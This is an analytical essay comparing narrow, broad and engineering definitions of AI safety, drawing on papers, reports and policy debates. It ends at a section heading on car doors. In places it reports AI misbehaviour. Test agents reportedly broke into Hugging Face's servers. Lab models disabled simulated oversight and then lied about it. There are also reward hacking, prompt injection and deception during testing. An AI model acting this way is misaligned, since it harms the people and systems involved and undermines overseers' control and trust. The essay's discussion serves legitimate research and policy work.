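# Narrow and broad definitions of AI risk: dangerous autonomous systems, misuse and engineering faults

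## The terms and the questions that divide the definitions

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm. It includes theoretical work on how future machines might behave, laboratory tests of current ones, and proposals for laws and company rules. People in the field disagree about which harms it covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no consensus on what makes a research topic part of the field. They add that a discipline's boundaries have practical effects because they influence who counts as an expert, which work gets funding and which researchers take part in political debate.

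The events that might count as AI risks can be very different. Some cars have electrically powered door latches, and if the power fails in a crash, the door may stay shut with people inside. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People describe both as failures of AI or of automation, and in both a machine behaved in a way its makers did not want. Whether one field should study both depends first on what some terms mean.

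### Automation and AI systems

Automation is the use of technology to do a task with little or no human involvement. A thermostat automates heating, and a car door controller automates the release of a latch. Many such devices contain an embedded system, a computer that controls part of the larger device it is built into. Its program may be just a fixed rule, such as sending current to the latch if someone pulls the handle while the car is stationary. An engineer can read that rule and predict what the latch will do.

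The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they can influence physical or virtual surroundings. The system's objective may be explicit or implicit. Inference separates such a system from the latch. A vision program, for example, has to infer what an image probably shows, because no engineer writes a rule for every pattern of pixels that might be a pedestrian.

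The line is less clear than these two examples make it look. The OECD counts both machine learning and knowledge-based approaches as AI, and the latter draw conclusions from facts and rules that people wrote down. A program with hand-written rules can therefore still meet the definition. So can a program that doesn't learn after it is sold, because the definition allows for different levels of autonomy and adaptiveness once a system is in use.

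An embedded system can also contain AI. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) warned that machine-learning tools can fail unpredictably and cripple the systems around them, such as those in cars, aircraft, hospitals and power plants. Some recent work leaves out much of this. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda linked to a meeting of more than 100 participants in May 2026, focuses on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. It excludes self-driving cars because they are narrow systems. A self-driving car still meets the OECD definition, so its exclusion reflects a choice about what the research should cover.

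### Faults, hazards and risk

A fault is a defect in a component or a design, such as a corroded wire, a wrong line of code or a missing backup. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. For example, a door latch without power is a hazard because it can cause harm when someone needs to get out. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) gives the example of machine vision software that misreads a "slow down" sign in fog.

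Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. In the technical sense that Habli gives, it is their product:

risk = likelihood × severity

Suppose a fault kills one person every year, and a rare disaster has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people. By the formula, the two risks are equal, because each has an expected harm of one death a year. Engineers could estimate the likelihood of the yearly death from accident records, but the rare disaster may have no record. Habli warns against treating any such figure as an objective quantity, because it rests on uncertainties that are hard to measure, such as how people will use a product.

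He defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The word "unacceptable" matters because nobody can remove all risk from a car, for example, so someone has to decide how much is tolerable, for whom and in return for what. Habli regards this as a social decision in which the people affected, or representatives they trust, should take part.

Aviation has a fairly plain standard of safety. Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond note in *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence* that a safe aircraft reaches its destination, keeps its passengers unharmed and does not hurt the environment. For AI they list several rival standards. A system might count as safe because it harms no one, because it does more good than harm, because it does less harm than whatever it replaced, or even because it could do less harm in future. A self-driving car that crashed less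 often than human drivers would improve on them but still injure people.

Safety engineers identify hazards in engineered systems, estimate their risk and reduce it to an acceptable level. They have traditionally used "harm" to mean physical damage, first to people and then to property, and later added psychological and environmental damage. People debating AI also apply the word to discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and threats to democratic institutions. Habli would keep both this wider range of harms and the methods of the older safety-critical industries.

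### Agents, misalignment and loss of control

An agent is an AI system that takes a sequence of actions towards a goal without approval of each step. *Singapore Consensus 2026* describes agents more fully as systems that can make plans, adapt when outcomes are uncertain, and act on their environment by creating files, doing things on the web or delegating tasks to other agents. This matters for safety because people have fewer chances to catch a mistake before it takes effect. For example, a user can reject a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent can mistakenly delete a file before anyone reviews the decision.

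Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users want. Two terms from systems engineering help distinguish it from an ordinary fault. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. A latch with a broken wire fails verification. A program rewarded for high test scores may get them by exploiting a loophole in the test. It may meet its specification exactly but fail validation, because the specification was a poor substitute for what the developers wanted. This failure is called goal misspecification. In a related failure, goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that fits its training data but wrongly applies it in new situations. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that research on both failures can count as hazard identification and analysis,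 so a problem that involves misalignment can still be an engineering problem.

Loss of control means that people can no longer stop or correct an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of general-purpose AI by more than 100 experts, counts only cases in which a system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that its operators shut down after a few days would not qualify, however much damage it had done. According to the report, loss of control requires a system with the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity.

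The experts judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. They used evidence published before December 2025, so their judgement predates the Hugging Face breach. They also report that researchers disagree widely about the future. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never develop the required abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour.

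### Two ways of sorting the risks

By 2019 many analysts divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system, for example by making a fake video to disrupt an election. An accident is harm that nobody intended, and the standard example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that these two categories leave out structural risk, in which a technology changes the circumstances under which people make decisions. Those changes can lead to harm even when the technology works as designed and nobody misuses it.

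Their historical comparison is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, and on one prominent reading, which historians still debate, this contributed to the outbreak and scope of the war. AI might create similar pressure by weakening nuclear deterrence. If it helped one state track another's missiles and submarines, the other state might fear that it could no longer strike back after an attack, and would then feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. This could happen even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

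Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate misuse, accidents and structural risk by asking what would happen if one person had behaved differently. The chance of misuse can fall considerably if a malicious user has no access, as can the chance of an accident if an engineer is more careful. Structural risk would stay about the same, because everyone else faces the same incentives. An event can belong to more than one class. Their example is the death that an Uber test car caused in 2018, where an apparent technical failure could be traced to commercial and career pressure on the engineers.

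Negligence fits poorly into the division between accident and misuse. One commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a LessWrong forum post about existential risk from AI, placed negligent harm between the two, because the harm is unintended but "accident" seems too mild a word. Another commenter, Rohin Shah, remarked that the Boeing 737 MAX crashes were accidents and that people still blame Boeing for them. His usage seems better, because whether anyone meant to cause harm is a separate question from whether anyone is to blame for it.

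The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also divides risks into three classes, which only roughly match those of Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Malicious use covers scams, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market and threats to human autonomy, come from widespread deployment. Malfunctions range from unreliable output to loss of control, so this class includes both engineering faults, such as a legal brief that cites a non-existent precedent, and the scenarios that worry people most, such as the permanent marginalisation of humanity.

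The glossary defines a malfunction as any failure of a system to operate as its developer or user intended, so everyday faults and loss of control both fall under that heading. The chapter on loss of control distinguishes the two. Everyday unintended behaviour does not amount to loss of control, which would require much greater capabilities and their use against oversight. A reader could therefore learn very little about either from a count of "malfunctions".

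Malicious use and malfunctions also overlap. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a website or database, and an agent that reads them acts against its user's intentions, so the incident is both an attack and a malfunction. The scope of the series has also changed. The 2025 edition addressed bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2026 edition leaves to other assessments.

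### Three definitions and five questions

The narrow definition of AI safety covers catastrophic harm from advanced systems that people may be unable to control. The broad definition, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, covers all work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The engineering definition defines AI safety as applying safety engineering methods to AI systems. The three definitions differ in how much weight they give the answers to five questions about any harmful event.

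1. Is an AI system involved? All three definitions presuppose one, so a latch that follows a fixed rule belongs to vehicle safety even on the broad definition. Involvement comes in degrees, however. Habli distinguishes direct causes, such as software that drives a car, from indirect ones, such as a program that advises a doctor who makes the final decision.

2. Did someone intend the harm? In safety engineering, unintended harm is an accident or incident, and harm that someone causes maliciously is a security event. The broad definition covers both. The narrow definition is harder to place: its concern with control points towards harm that nobody intended, yet Harding and Kirk-Giannini list help with large-scale terrorism among the catastrophic harms.

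3. Does the system act against attempts to stop it, and why? A simple controller may go on applying its rule while a person struggles to override it. An agent may be following an attacker's hidden instructions. Or a system may have a goal that it cannot reach once someone switches it off, which gives it a reason to resist. An observer might have trouble telling these apart. In laboratory tests that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, models under instructions to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and made false statements about it afterwards. With an order like that, it is difficult to know how much of the behaviour to put down to the wording. The narrow definition depends on this question more than the others do.

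4. How large and how reversible could the harm be? The product of likelihood and severity has no separate term for reversibility. A manufacturer can recall a car with a bad latch, but a developer cannot recall an AI model once the numerical weights that make it work are available for public download. Size is not simple either. Einarsson and colleagues give the example of one person who develops body-image problems from a social media feed, which may not look like a serious harm until the feed reaches millions of people a day. Their workshop was prepared to call the total catastrophic, though it is hardly the kind of catastrophe that the narrow definition has in view.

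5. Would established engineering methods have prevented it? For the latch, a hazard analysis that includes a crash without power points straight to a backup release. General-purpose AI is more awkward. Habli notes that its developers often avoid fixing a purpose for it, and that the companies deploying it often cannot inspect the model or its training data, which leaves them unable to estimate the likelihood of harm accurately. Tests also lose value when a model can distinguish them from real use, and models do this more often than they did. Even so, *Singapore Consensus 2026* arranges its research on AI development in the classic order of safety engineering: specify the behaviour, design a system to match, verify the result. If that sequence can be made to work for agents like those that broke into Hugging Face, the engineering definition has room for both them and any AI that ends up in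 a car door.

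## The arguments for a narrow and for a broad field

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, explains the field with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The robot might knock over a vase to cross the room faster. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision. It might also push a wet mop into an electrical socket while trying new ways of cleaning. The paper calls such mishaps accidents, which it defines as unintended harm that results from the poor design of an AI system.

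The definition sets no minimum for the harm, so it covers anything from a broken vase to a catastrophe. Public discussion at the time focused on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, and the researchers thought such scenarios encouraged imprecise speculation. They preferred problems that people could experiment on with existing systems, and expected these problems to matter more as machines became more autonomous.

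The vase example helps to explain that expectation. A designer can subtract points for a broken vase, but a robot can also damage sockets, walls and more things in the office than anyone could list. Penalising every change to the room would cover all of them, but it would also give the robot a reason to stop people from changing anything. A factory robot would pose the same problem with more at stake.

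The definition covered harms of widely varying severity but fairly few kinds. Although Amodei and colleagues supported work on privacy, security, fairness and economic effects, they treated all of it as separate from accidents.

Soon afterwards, a writer on an online forum for effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, suggested that people worried about superintelligence should talk less about "AI risk" and more about "AI accidents". The writer described a single scale of accidents, from a self-driving car crash through a household robot that cooks the cat for dinner to a superintelligent machine with a fatal goal. The writer argued that sceptics could agree about the lower end of the scale, and that newcomers would understand that the danger involved no malice.

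A commenter objected to a broad definition because robots crash into things all the time, so perhaps 90% of robotics would qualify as accident prevention. A student taking a class in AI safety would not know whether to expect robot mishaps or the alignment problem (giving advanced AI systems goals that match what people want), and funders would have the same trouble. The commenter recalled that chemists had relabelled their work as nanotechnology in the 2000s, when there was money for it. The writer replied that money was more likely to reach work on superintelligence if that work shared a name with ordinary AI safety, but neither of them had figures.

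### The case for a narrow field

By 2024 the term "AI safety" covered much more than accidents. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, reported that people applied it to human extinction, biased algorithms and a lack of diversity in generated pictures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than a decade that advanced AI could kill everyone, told Albergotti that preventing human extinction and making banks' AI systems lend fairly should have different names, because "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently".

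The two problems seem to need different research. An auditor who suspects a loan program of discrimination can compare its decisions across groups of applicants and look for the cause in the data. The people Yudkowsky has in mind worry about machines that do not exist yet. In a 2020 passage quoted by Harding and Kirk-Giannini, Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, described the concern that people might build agents much more intelligent than themselves, with goals that conflict with their own, and that humanity might then become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo called the subject AGI safety, after artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

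Whether this deserves its own field depends partly on whether the danger is real. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, breaks the case for it into three premises:

1. People can build a machine that is vastly better than a human at the kinds of thinking needed to take over the world.
2. They can do so in the not too distant future.
3. Unless they take care over its goals, the machine may develop very different ones and put them before human welfare.

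Häggström, a mathematician, supports the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence through a crude local search, and it would be strange if that search had found the best possible mind. For the second, he cites forecasts that fell from decades in 2020 to less than ten years by 2024. The third rests on the idea that almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, and on arguments that an agent may have reason to resist shutdown. He concedes that nobody has proved it mathematically. Some critics reject the whole argument, and he quotes Meredith Whittaker, whom he describes as an AI ethicist, calling existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story".

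If the three premises hold, someone should work on the problem, but it doesn't follow that the term "AI safety" should refer only to that work. A person could accept all three and still want researchers on bias and on superintelligence to attend the same conferences.

The argument about money and attention concerns the label more directly. Albergotti compares AI safety with workplace safety in the United States, where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration protects workers from physical harm. He asks readers to imagine that the agency also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people after layoffs, check the safety of every product and cut carbon emissions. He thinks no single agency or profession could do all that. He sees the same tendency in the US government's AI Safety Institute, whose mandate then ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

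Many researchers in AI ethics, who study present problems such as bias, deepfakes and privacy, make the reverse complaint, that talk of extinction takes attention away from these problems. Häggström finds that demands for the other camp to be quieter come overwhelmingly from the ethicists, though he admits that his own sympathies are mainly with AI safety. He also questions the assumption that the total amount of attention is fixed. If the total grows, a field can have a smaller share and still receive more. For example, suppose AI ethics has 40% of a budget of 100. If interest in extinction doubles the budget and cuts the ethicists' share to 30%, their funding rises from 40 to 60.

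Two preliminary studies from 2023 suggest that something like this may have happened. Grunewald looked at several measures of attention to AI ethics after a surge of news about extinction that spring, and found a substantial net increase over the rest of the year. In Friedrich's experiment, people who first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on ethical problems. Häggström calls neither study conclusive, since much else happened in AI in 2023. Both studies also test only whether the narrow topic harms the broader ones, so they are not evidence for or against the opposite effect, which Yudkowsky and the forum commenter fear.

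Supporters of a narrow definition also worry about politics. In March 2024 a committee that advises the White House on AI held a panel on what the term should cover. One attendee told Albergotti of a concern that the broad definition grouped contested matters, such as content moderation, with fairly uncontroversial ones, such as preventing biological weapons, and that conservatives might come to regard all of it as "woke AI". Google's image generator had recently depicted America's founding fathers as Black, and advocates feared that such incidents would discredit the whole safety movement. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with existential risk, recommended naming each specific problem, such as deepfakes.

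The fear was reasonable. Krueger, a researcher who helped to set up the UK's AI Safety Institute, later wrote a history of these terms, *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*. He reports that the Trump administration and technology interests used the association with "wokeness" to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He is unsure how well the tactic worked, but links it to a partial shift from the term "AI safety" to "AI security".

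A narrow label can also reduce political support for AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) warn in *AI Safety for Everyone* that people who do not believe predictions of extinction may resist safety measures they think are based on those predictions. A legislator who thinks superintelligence is science fiction could still want tests for a program that reads X-rays.

### Who used the words first

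Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, denies that anyone has broadened the field. She told Albergotti that academic researchers first defined the problem of safe algorithmic systems, and that "trust and safety" teams at technology companies built on their work. In her account, these groups always understood safety broadly, and the British government narrowed the idea in 2023 when it set up an institute for technical questions about future advanced systems. American policy kept the older meaning, which included the mental health of young people, fraud against the elderly and surveillance of workers.

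In a speech during the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and asked whether that was not existential for her. Wang (2024) quotes the passage in *Contesting AI Safety*.

Krueger remembers a different order of events, in which people worried about extinction took up the term "AI safety" around 2015 and deliberately included topics like self-driving cars to make their concern respectable. He gives *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example. The plan worked well enough that researchers with no interest in extinction began to call themselves AI safety researchers, so the original group popularised "AI existential safety" to distinguish themselves. Others used "alignment" for the problem of superintelligent systems with the wrong goals. Krueger recently met a researcher who claimed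 to do alignment and "not that crazy safety stuff", and he thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

Both accounts can be largely true, because Nelson mostly describes the research, while Krueger mostly describes how the phrase "AI safety" was used. People studied harmful algorithms long before they called that work AI safety. Albergotti agrees with Krueger that for most of the preceding decade the phrase was used mainly by a small group concerned with catastrophe, while researchers on bias and surveillance saw themselves as working in separate fields. The 2016 paper is also consistent with Krueger's account, since it left out fairness and privacy.

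Motives are harder to establish. Yudkowsky guesses that bias researchers want to broaden every term for work on preventing extinction in order to destroy that work. This fits poorly with Krueger's account, in which the first people to broaden the term were themselves worried about extinction. In any case, the original definition may not be the most useful one.

### Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument

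Harding and Kirk-Giannini set history aside and ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have. They start by observing that researchers often accept the broad definition when someone states it, but then treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. They cite a study that describes members of the AI safety community as interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events".

Trying to improve a concept, which philosophers call conceptual engineering, requires a view of what the concept is for. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the concept of AI safety should explain why the central research programmes belong to one field and should help to reduce the harm that AI systems cause. They accept that a definition can cause harm only indirectly, through its influence on funding and policy.

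The field includes philosophers who ask whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, and programmers who build detectors for unusual inputs. The two groups share no method and hardly any vocabulary, but they belong together on the broad definition because both are trying to prevent harm from AI.

The same grouping is hard to explain under the narrow definition, because most technical work in the field experiments on existing models. Making a model robust to hostile inputs, or working out how it arrives at an answer, is useful whether the harm is an insult or a massacre. The causes can also overlap. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such material.

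The engineering definition leaves out different research. No engineering method seems well suited to asking whether intelligent machines would have reasons to harm people, and proposals to license AI models by the computing power used to train them would not count as engineering either. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that every definition narrower than theirs cuts useful connections, and that any broader one would include projects with nothing in common.

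If AI safety means work that mainly aims to reduce harm, it excludes work on the legitimacy of power, on justice for people AI has already harmed, and on how AI could improve political representation. Such work can still belong to AI ethics or political philosophy.

For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects by how much harm from AI it can expect them to prevent, and governments consult whoever knows most about preventing that harm. The second ranks only projects about catastrophes from future systems. The third considers harms of any kind, but only projects that use engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the first community to prevent the most harm, because the other two automatically exclude some useful projects and experts.

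Supporters of a broad field also argue that a narrow one encourages gatekeeping. Suppose two teams run the same experiment on a present-day model. One writes that the result will help to control future superintelligent systems, and the other doesn't mention them. A field that exists to prevent future catastrophes has a reason to accept only the first paper, although the experiments are identical. In practice, the people who make that claim will be those who already believe in the catastrophe.

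Their last complaint is "safety-washing", in which a company talks about safety to look responsible while it resists effective regulation. For example, a firm could express great concern about future extinction while opposing rules on what it sells now. An AlgoSoc opinion piece (2023) made a similar charge against the UK summit, whose host, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, had interviewed Elon Musk despite what the piece called his "abysmal safety track record".

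Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a broad field would not automatically neglect catastrophes, because an unbiased ranking would put work on catastrophes first if it prevented the most harm per project. They suspect that it does not prevent the most harm. They recommend that AI companies not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that research on both kinds of harm appear at the same conferences.

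### Analysis: does one ranking settle the division of labour?

The replies that follow are analysis, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not discuss them. The comparison of the three communities is less informative than it looks, because the winner follows from the set-up. Let *h*(*p*) be the harm that project *p* would prevent, let *P* be all the available projects, and let *N* be a shorter list taken from *P*. Then

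max *h*(*p*) over *P* ≥ max *h*(*p*) over *N*

The best project on a long list can't be worse than the best on part of the same list. This argument applies to any restriction, so it would count equally against cancer charities, which ignore heart disease. It also works only if the people choosing know *h*(*p*).

Ranking AI projects by how many deaths they can be expected to prevent often depends on a probability that experts dispute by far more than a factor of ten. Suppose a project would cut the chance of some disaster by a tenth, and the disaster would kill a million people. If the chance of the disaster is one in a thousand, the project prevents 100 expected deaths. At one in ten thousand it prevents 10, and at one in a hundred it prevents 1,000. A project on hospital software that reliably prevents 50 deaths would therefore rank higher at the lowest of these probabilities and lower at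 the other two. People who disagreed about the scope of the field would now disagree about the probability of the disaster.

People who share an aim also do not necessarily belong in the same field. Doctors all try to reduce illness, but surgery and psychiatry have separate departments, training and journals. A reviewer who can judge an audit of a loan program may be unable to judge a proof about superintelligent agents. Specialised fields let people learn one set of methods properly and have competent colleagues check their work. The term can therefore merit a broad definition even if Yudkowsky is right that different problems need different people.

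Shared causes are a better reason to merge teams than shared aims. If hate speech and bomb instructions both come from the training text, the same people should probably study both. That reason applies much less to a biased loan program and an agent that hides its goals.

The gatekeeping objection also applies to the broad definition, though less strongly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count a project as AI safety if it is "aimed at" preventing or reducing harm. If two teams ran the same experiment, one to prevent harm and the other to make a product more accurate, only the first would be doing AI safety under this definition. Most researchers could easily mention harm in an introduction, so the barrier is low, but it still depends on a project's stated purpose rather than on what the experiment contributes.

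### Safety as an engineering method

Another way to unify the field is by its working methods. Dobbe argued in 2022 that AI developers should continuously apply the lessons of safety science, the discipline behind standards for cars and industrial controls. Weidinger and colleagues proposed in 2023 that evaluators should look beyond a model's data and design to the people and institutions around it, because they also affect whether anyone gets hurt.

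The position of Weidinger's group is open to interpretation. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, read them as wanting AI safety research to become fully part of safety science. In the sentence that Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote, the group recommends an approach "inspired by" system safety, which is a weaker claim because a field can borrow methods from engineering without consisting of them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also point out that if engineers and AI safety researchers shared only the aim of preventing harm, the engineering definition would be the same as the broad one.

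The strongest argument for a system-wide approach is that the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on its use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a dangerous link. The email may contain only a polite reminder about a deadline. The danger is in the linked web page, which is not part of the language model's input. A model could avoid writing any email usable for phishing only by refusing to write emails at all.

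They find the same pattern in biology, where most questions a bioterrorist would ask are also ordinary questions for a biologist. They conclude that the main defences should be outside the model. Email filters and lists of dangerous websites, for example, stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They also want testers to spend less effort on showing that a model can be misused, which is always true, and more on warning early of what attackers will soon be able to do.

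Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse and consider it weaker for accidents and bias. They also allow exceptions. For example, a model should refuse to make sexual images of children, because these are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense inside the model and others in the wider system, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Because Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, the two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest.

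Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, has an example closer to traditional engineering. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they begin treating sepsis, so the tool was partly predicting a diagnosis that someone had already made. Researchers who studied only the model might miss this mistake, but they would find it by following a patient through the ward.

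Sepsis software has a fixed job that an engineer can write down, but autonomous, agentic systems choose their own steps. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's sharpest objection to the engineering definition is that harms from such systems have no analogue in traditional safety engineering. If they are right, a field that used only the established methods would be weakest where many people expect the greatest danger.

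Narayanan and Kapoor think engineers can cope with the risks. They separate accidents from misalignment and call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They argue that if a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of something important.

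That works for a robot whose faults are visible early, but less well for one that behaves during tests and misbehaves afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an important engineering problem, and argue that developers have advantages in detecting it because they can examine the system's internals and use other AI systems. They may be right, but this is a forecast about future detection methods. They made it before the Hugging Face breach, which began during a test, the stage at which they expect developers to discover bad behaviour without much harm.

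Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, answers the same objection with the history of aviation. Early aircraft inspections were primitive, and today's airworthiness rules came from decades of learning from failures. Standards for AI could develop the same way. She proposes a confidential database of near misses, like the one in aviation, and bodies that audit models the way drug-safety committees review medicines.

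Aviation learned from crashes because the industry and its investigators survived each one and could study the wreckage, but gradual learning would help much less against a failure that nobody could reverse. Researchers on the narrow side have such a failure in mind, which is probably why some of them distrust the engineering model altogether. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, complained that many policy proposals fail to confront the realities of creating powerful AI safely.

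Still, "no analogue" is too strong. Banks require two people to approve large payments because one employee might be dishonest, and security engineers routinely plan for an opponent who hides and adapts. These methods were designed for people and may not work against a more capable machine, but they give engineers a starting point.

### How the meaning of "safety" has widened

Safety scientists' claim to the word "safety" is older than Nelson's or Krueger's. Fearnley and Habli take as their baseline safety science's idea of unacceptable risk, which traditionally covered mainly physical harms, and ask how far the usual meaning of "safety" in AI has moved from it.

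They borrow the idea of concept creep from Nick Haslam, a psychologist who described in 2016 how words for harm expand. In the 1970s researchers used "bullying" for children's deliberate and repeated aggression against someone weaker. Researchers later included single or unintended acts, and Haslam calls this spread to milder cases vertical creep. They also applied the word to adults at work and to messages online, and he calls this spread to new kinds of case horizontal creep.

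For AI, the vertical change is that researchers now count milder psychological effects. They always counted trauma, and now they also include anxiety, loneliness and dependence on a chatbot. In one study that Fearnley and Habli cite, the mental state of more than a third of participants deteriorated after regular conversations with chatbots that played characters. Many of these effects are mild for most people but serious for a vulnerable few, which is one reason to study them.

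The horizontal change added two kinds of harm: systemic injustice, such as biased hiring or damage to democratic institutions, and existential risk. This is a problem for those who see the narrow definition as the original one, because to a safety scientist existential risk is as much an addition as systemic injustice.

It is a strange addition, though, because human death has always been at the centre of safety science, and extinction is death on the largest possible scale. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of the ability to create a worthwhile future. Those losses are new to safety science, but the rest of existential risk differs from an air crash more in its size and supposed cause than in the kind of harm.

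They decline to say whether the expansion is good overall. A wider concept encourages people to consider risks that interact, and it could improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry more than sixty years ago. Once "safe" can mean several things, a developer has to specify which harms the argument covers, who might suffer them and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

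The drawbacks of a broad field are conflict and vagueness. After the 2023 summit, John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Others objected to the inclusion of extinction and to its links with effective altruism. Fearnley and Habli warn that engineers cannot test for safety if the term covers everything.

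They also cite Ren and colleagues on a different form of safety-washing, in which a company presents a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety. A loose definition makes this easier, because more accurate answers can count as safer ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini blame safety-washing on narrow definitions, which let a firm talk about distant risks while neglecting present ones. Both mechanisms are plausible, so the risk of safety-washing is a weak reason to prefer either definition. Requiring companies to state which harm they have reduced, and how they measured it, would help under either definition.

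Vagueness is also useful. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", something that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on exactly what it means. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* used "safe" mainly to describe ordinary operation, and it also covered discrimination. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 was mostly about mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could meet either document's standards without meeting the other's, yet the people behind both could say they were working on AI safety.

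### What published research is about

Most of these arguments rest on impressions of what researchers do. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed the literature to find out. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large indexes of academic publications, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search also required terms for some stage in a system's life, from design to removal. To find influential work outside journals, they also started from 11 well-known papers and followed citations.

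They found 2,666 papers through the indexes and another 117 through citations. They read titles and abstracts, then full texts, and excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give a clear need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one very specific use. That left 383 papers, about one in seven, which they sorted by type of risk. The table lists the types from most to least frequent, with a topic from an influential paper on each.

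| Type of risk | Example of a topic |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Detecting inputs unlike the training data |
| Lack of monitoring | Checking methods that explain a network's output |
| System misspecification | Making a trained model forget some of its data |
| Lack of control enforcement | Training language models to follow instructions |
| Unsafe exploration | Testing whether a system can learn without dangerous trials |
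| Adversarial attacks | Resisting inputs that someone has altered to cause errors |
| Non-stationary distributions | Coping with conditions that differ from training |
| Undesirable behaviour | Designing agents that accept correction |

Kasirzadeh reports that roughly two thirds of the papers proposed or tested a way to reduce a risk, and that a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction. She and Gyevnar see the field as continuing older work on technological safety. For example, research on controlling agents resembles control theory, and research on hostile inputs resembles cybersecurity.

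The review is good evidence that a lot of research under this description has nothing to do with superintelligence. It is weaker evidence about proportions, because the search terms affect which papers it finds. Machine learning researchers commonly use "robust" to describe methods that tolerate bad data, so a search for the word will find many papers about noise, and noise was the largest category. The review also leaves out discussions on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum and covers preprints only through citations. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps, which matter especially here because researchers who worry about extinction do much of their work on those forums and in preprints.

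The search also ended less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, before AI agents were in wide use, so a new search might find many more papers in the table's last row. That row covers whether a machine accepts correction, which is both an engineering question and the main concern of people who argue for a narrow field.

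## Car doors that trap people: an embedded fault without AI

Electrically powered car doors are a test case for the first of the five questions, whether an AI system has to be involved. People have died in burning cars whose doors would not open, and the official accounts of the problem describe batteries, latches and levers but no component that learns or infers. A field that exists to prevent harm from machines might still be expected to study the problem.

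### How the door works and where it fails

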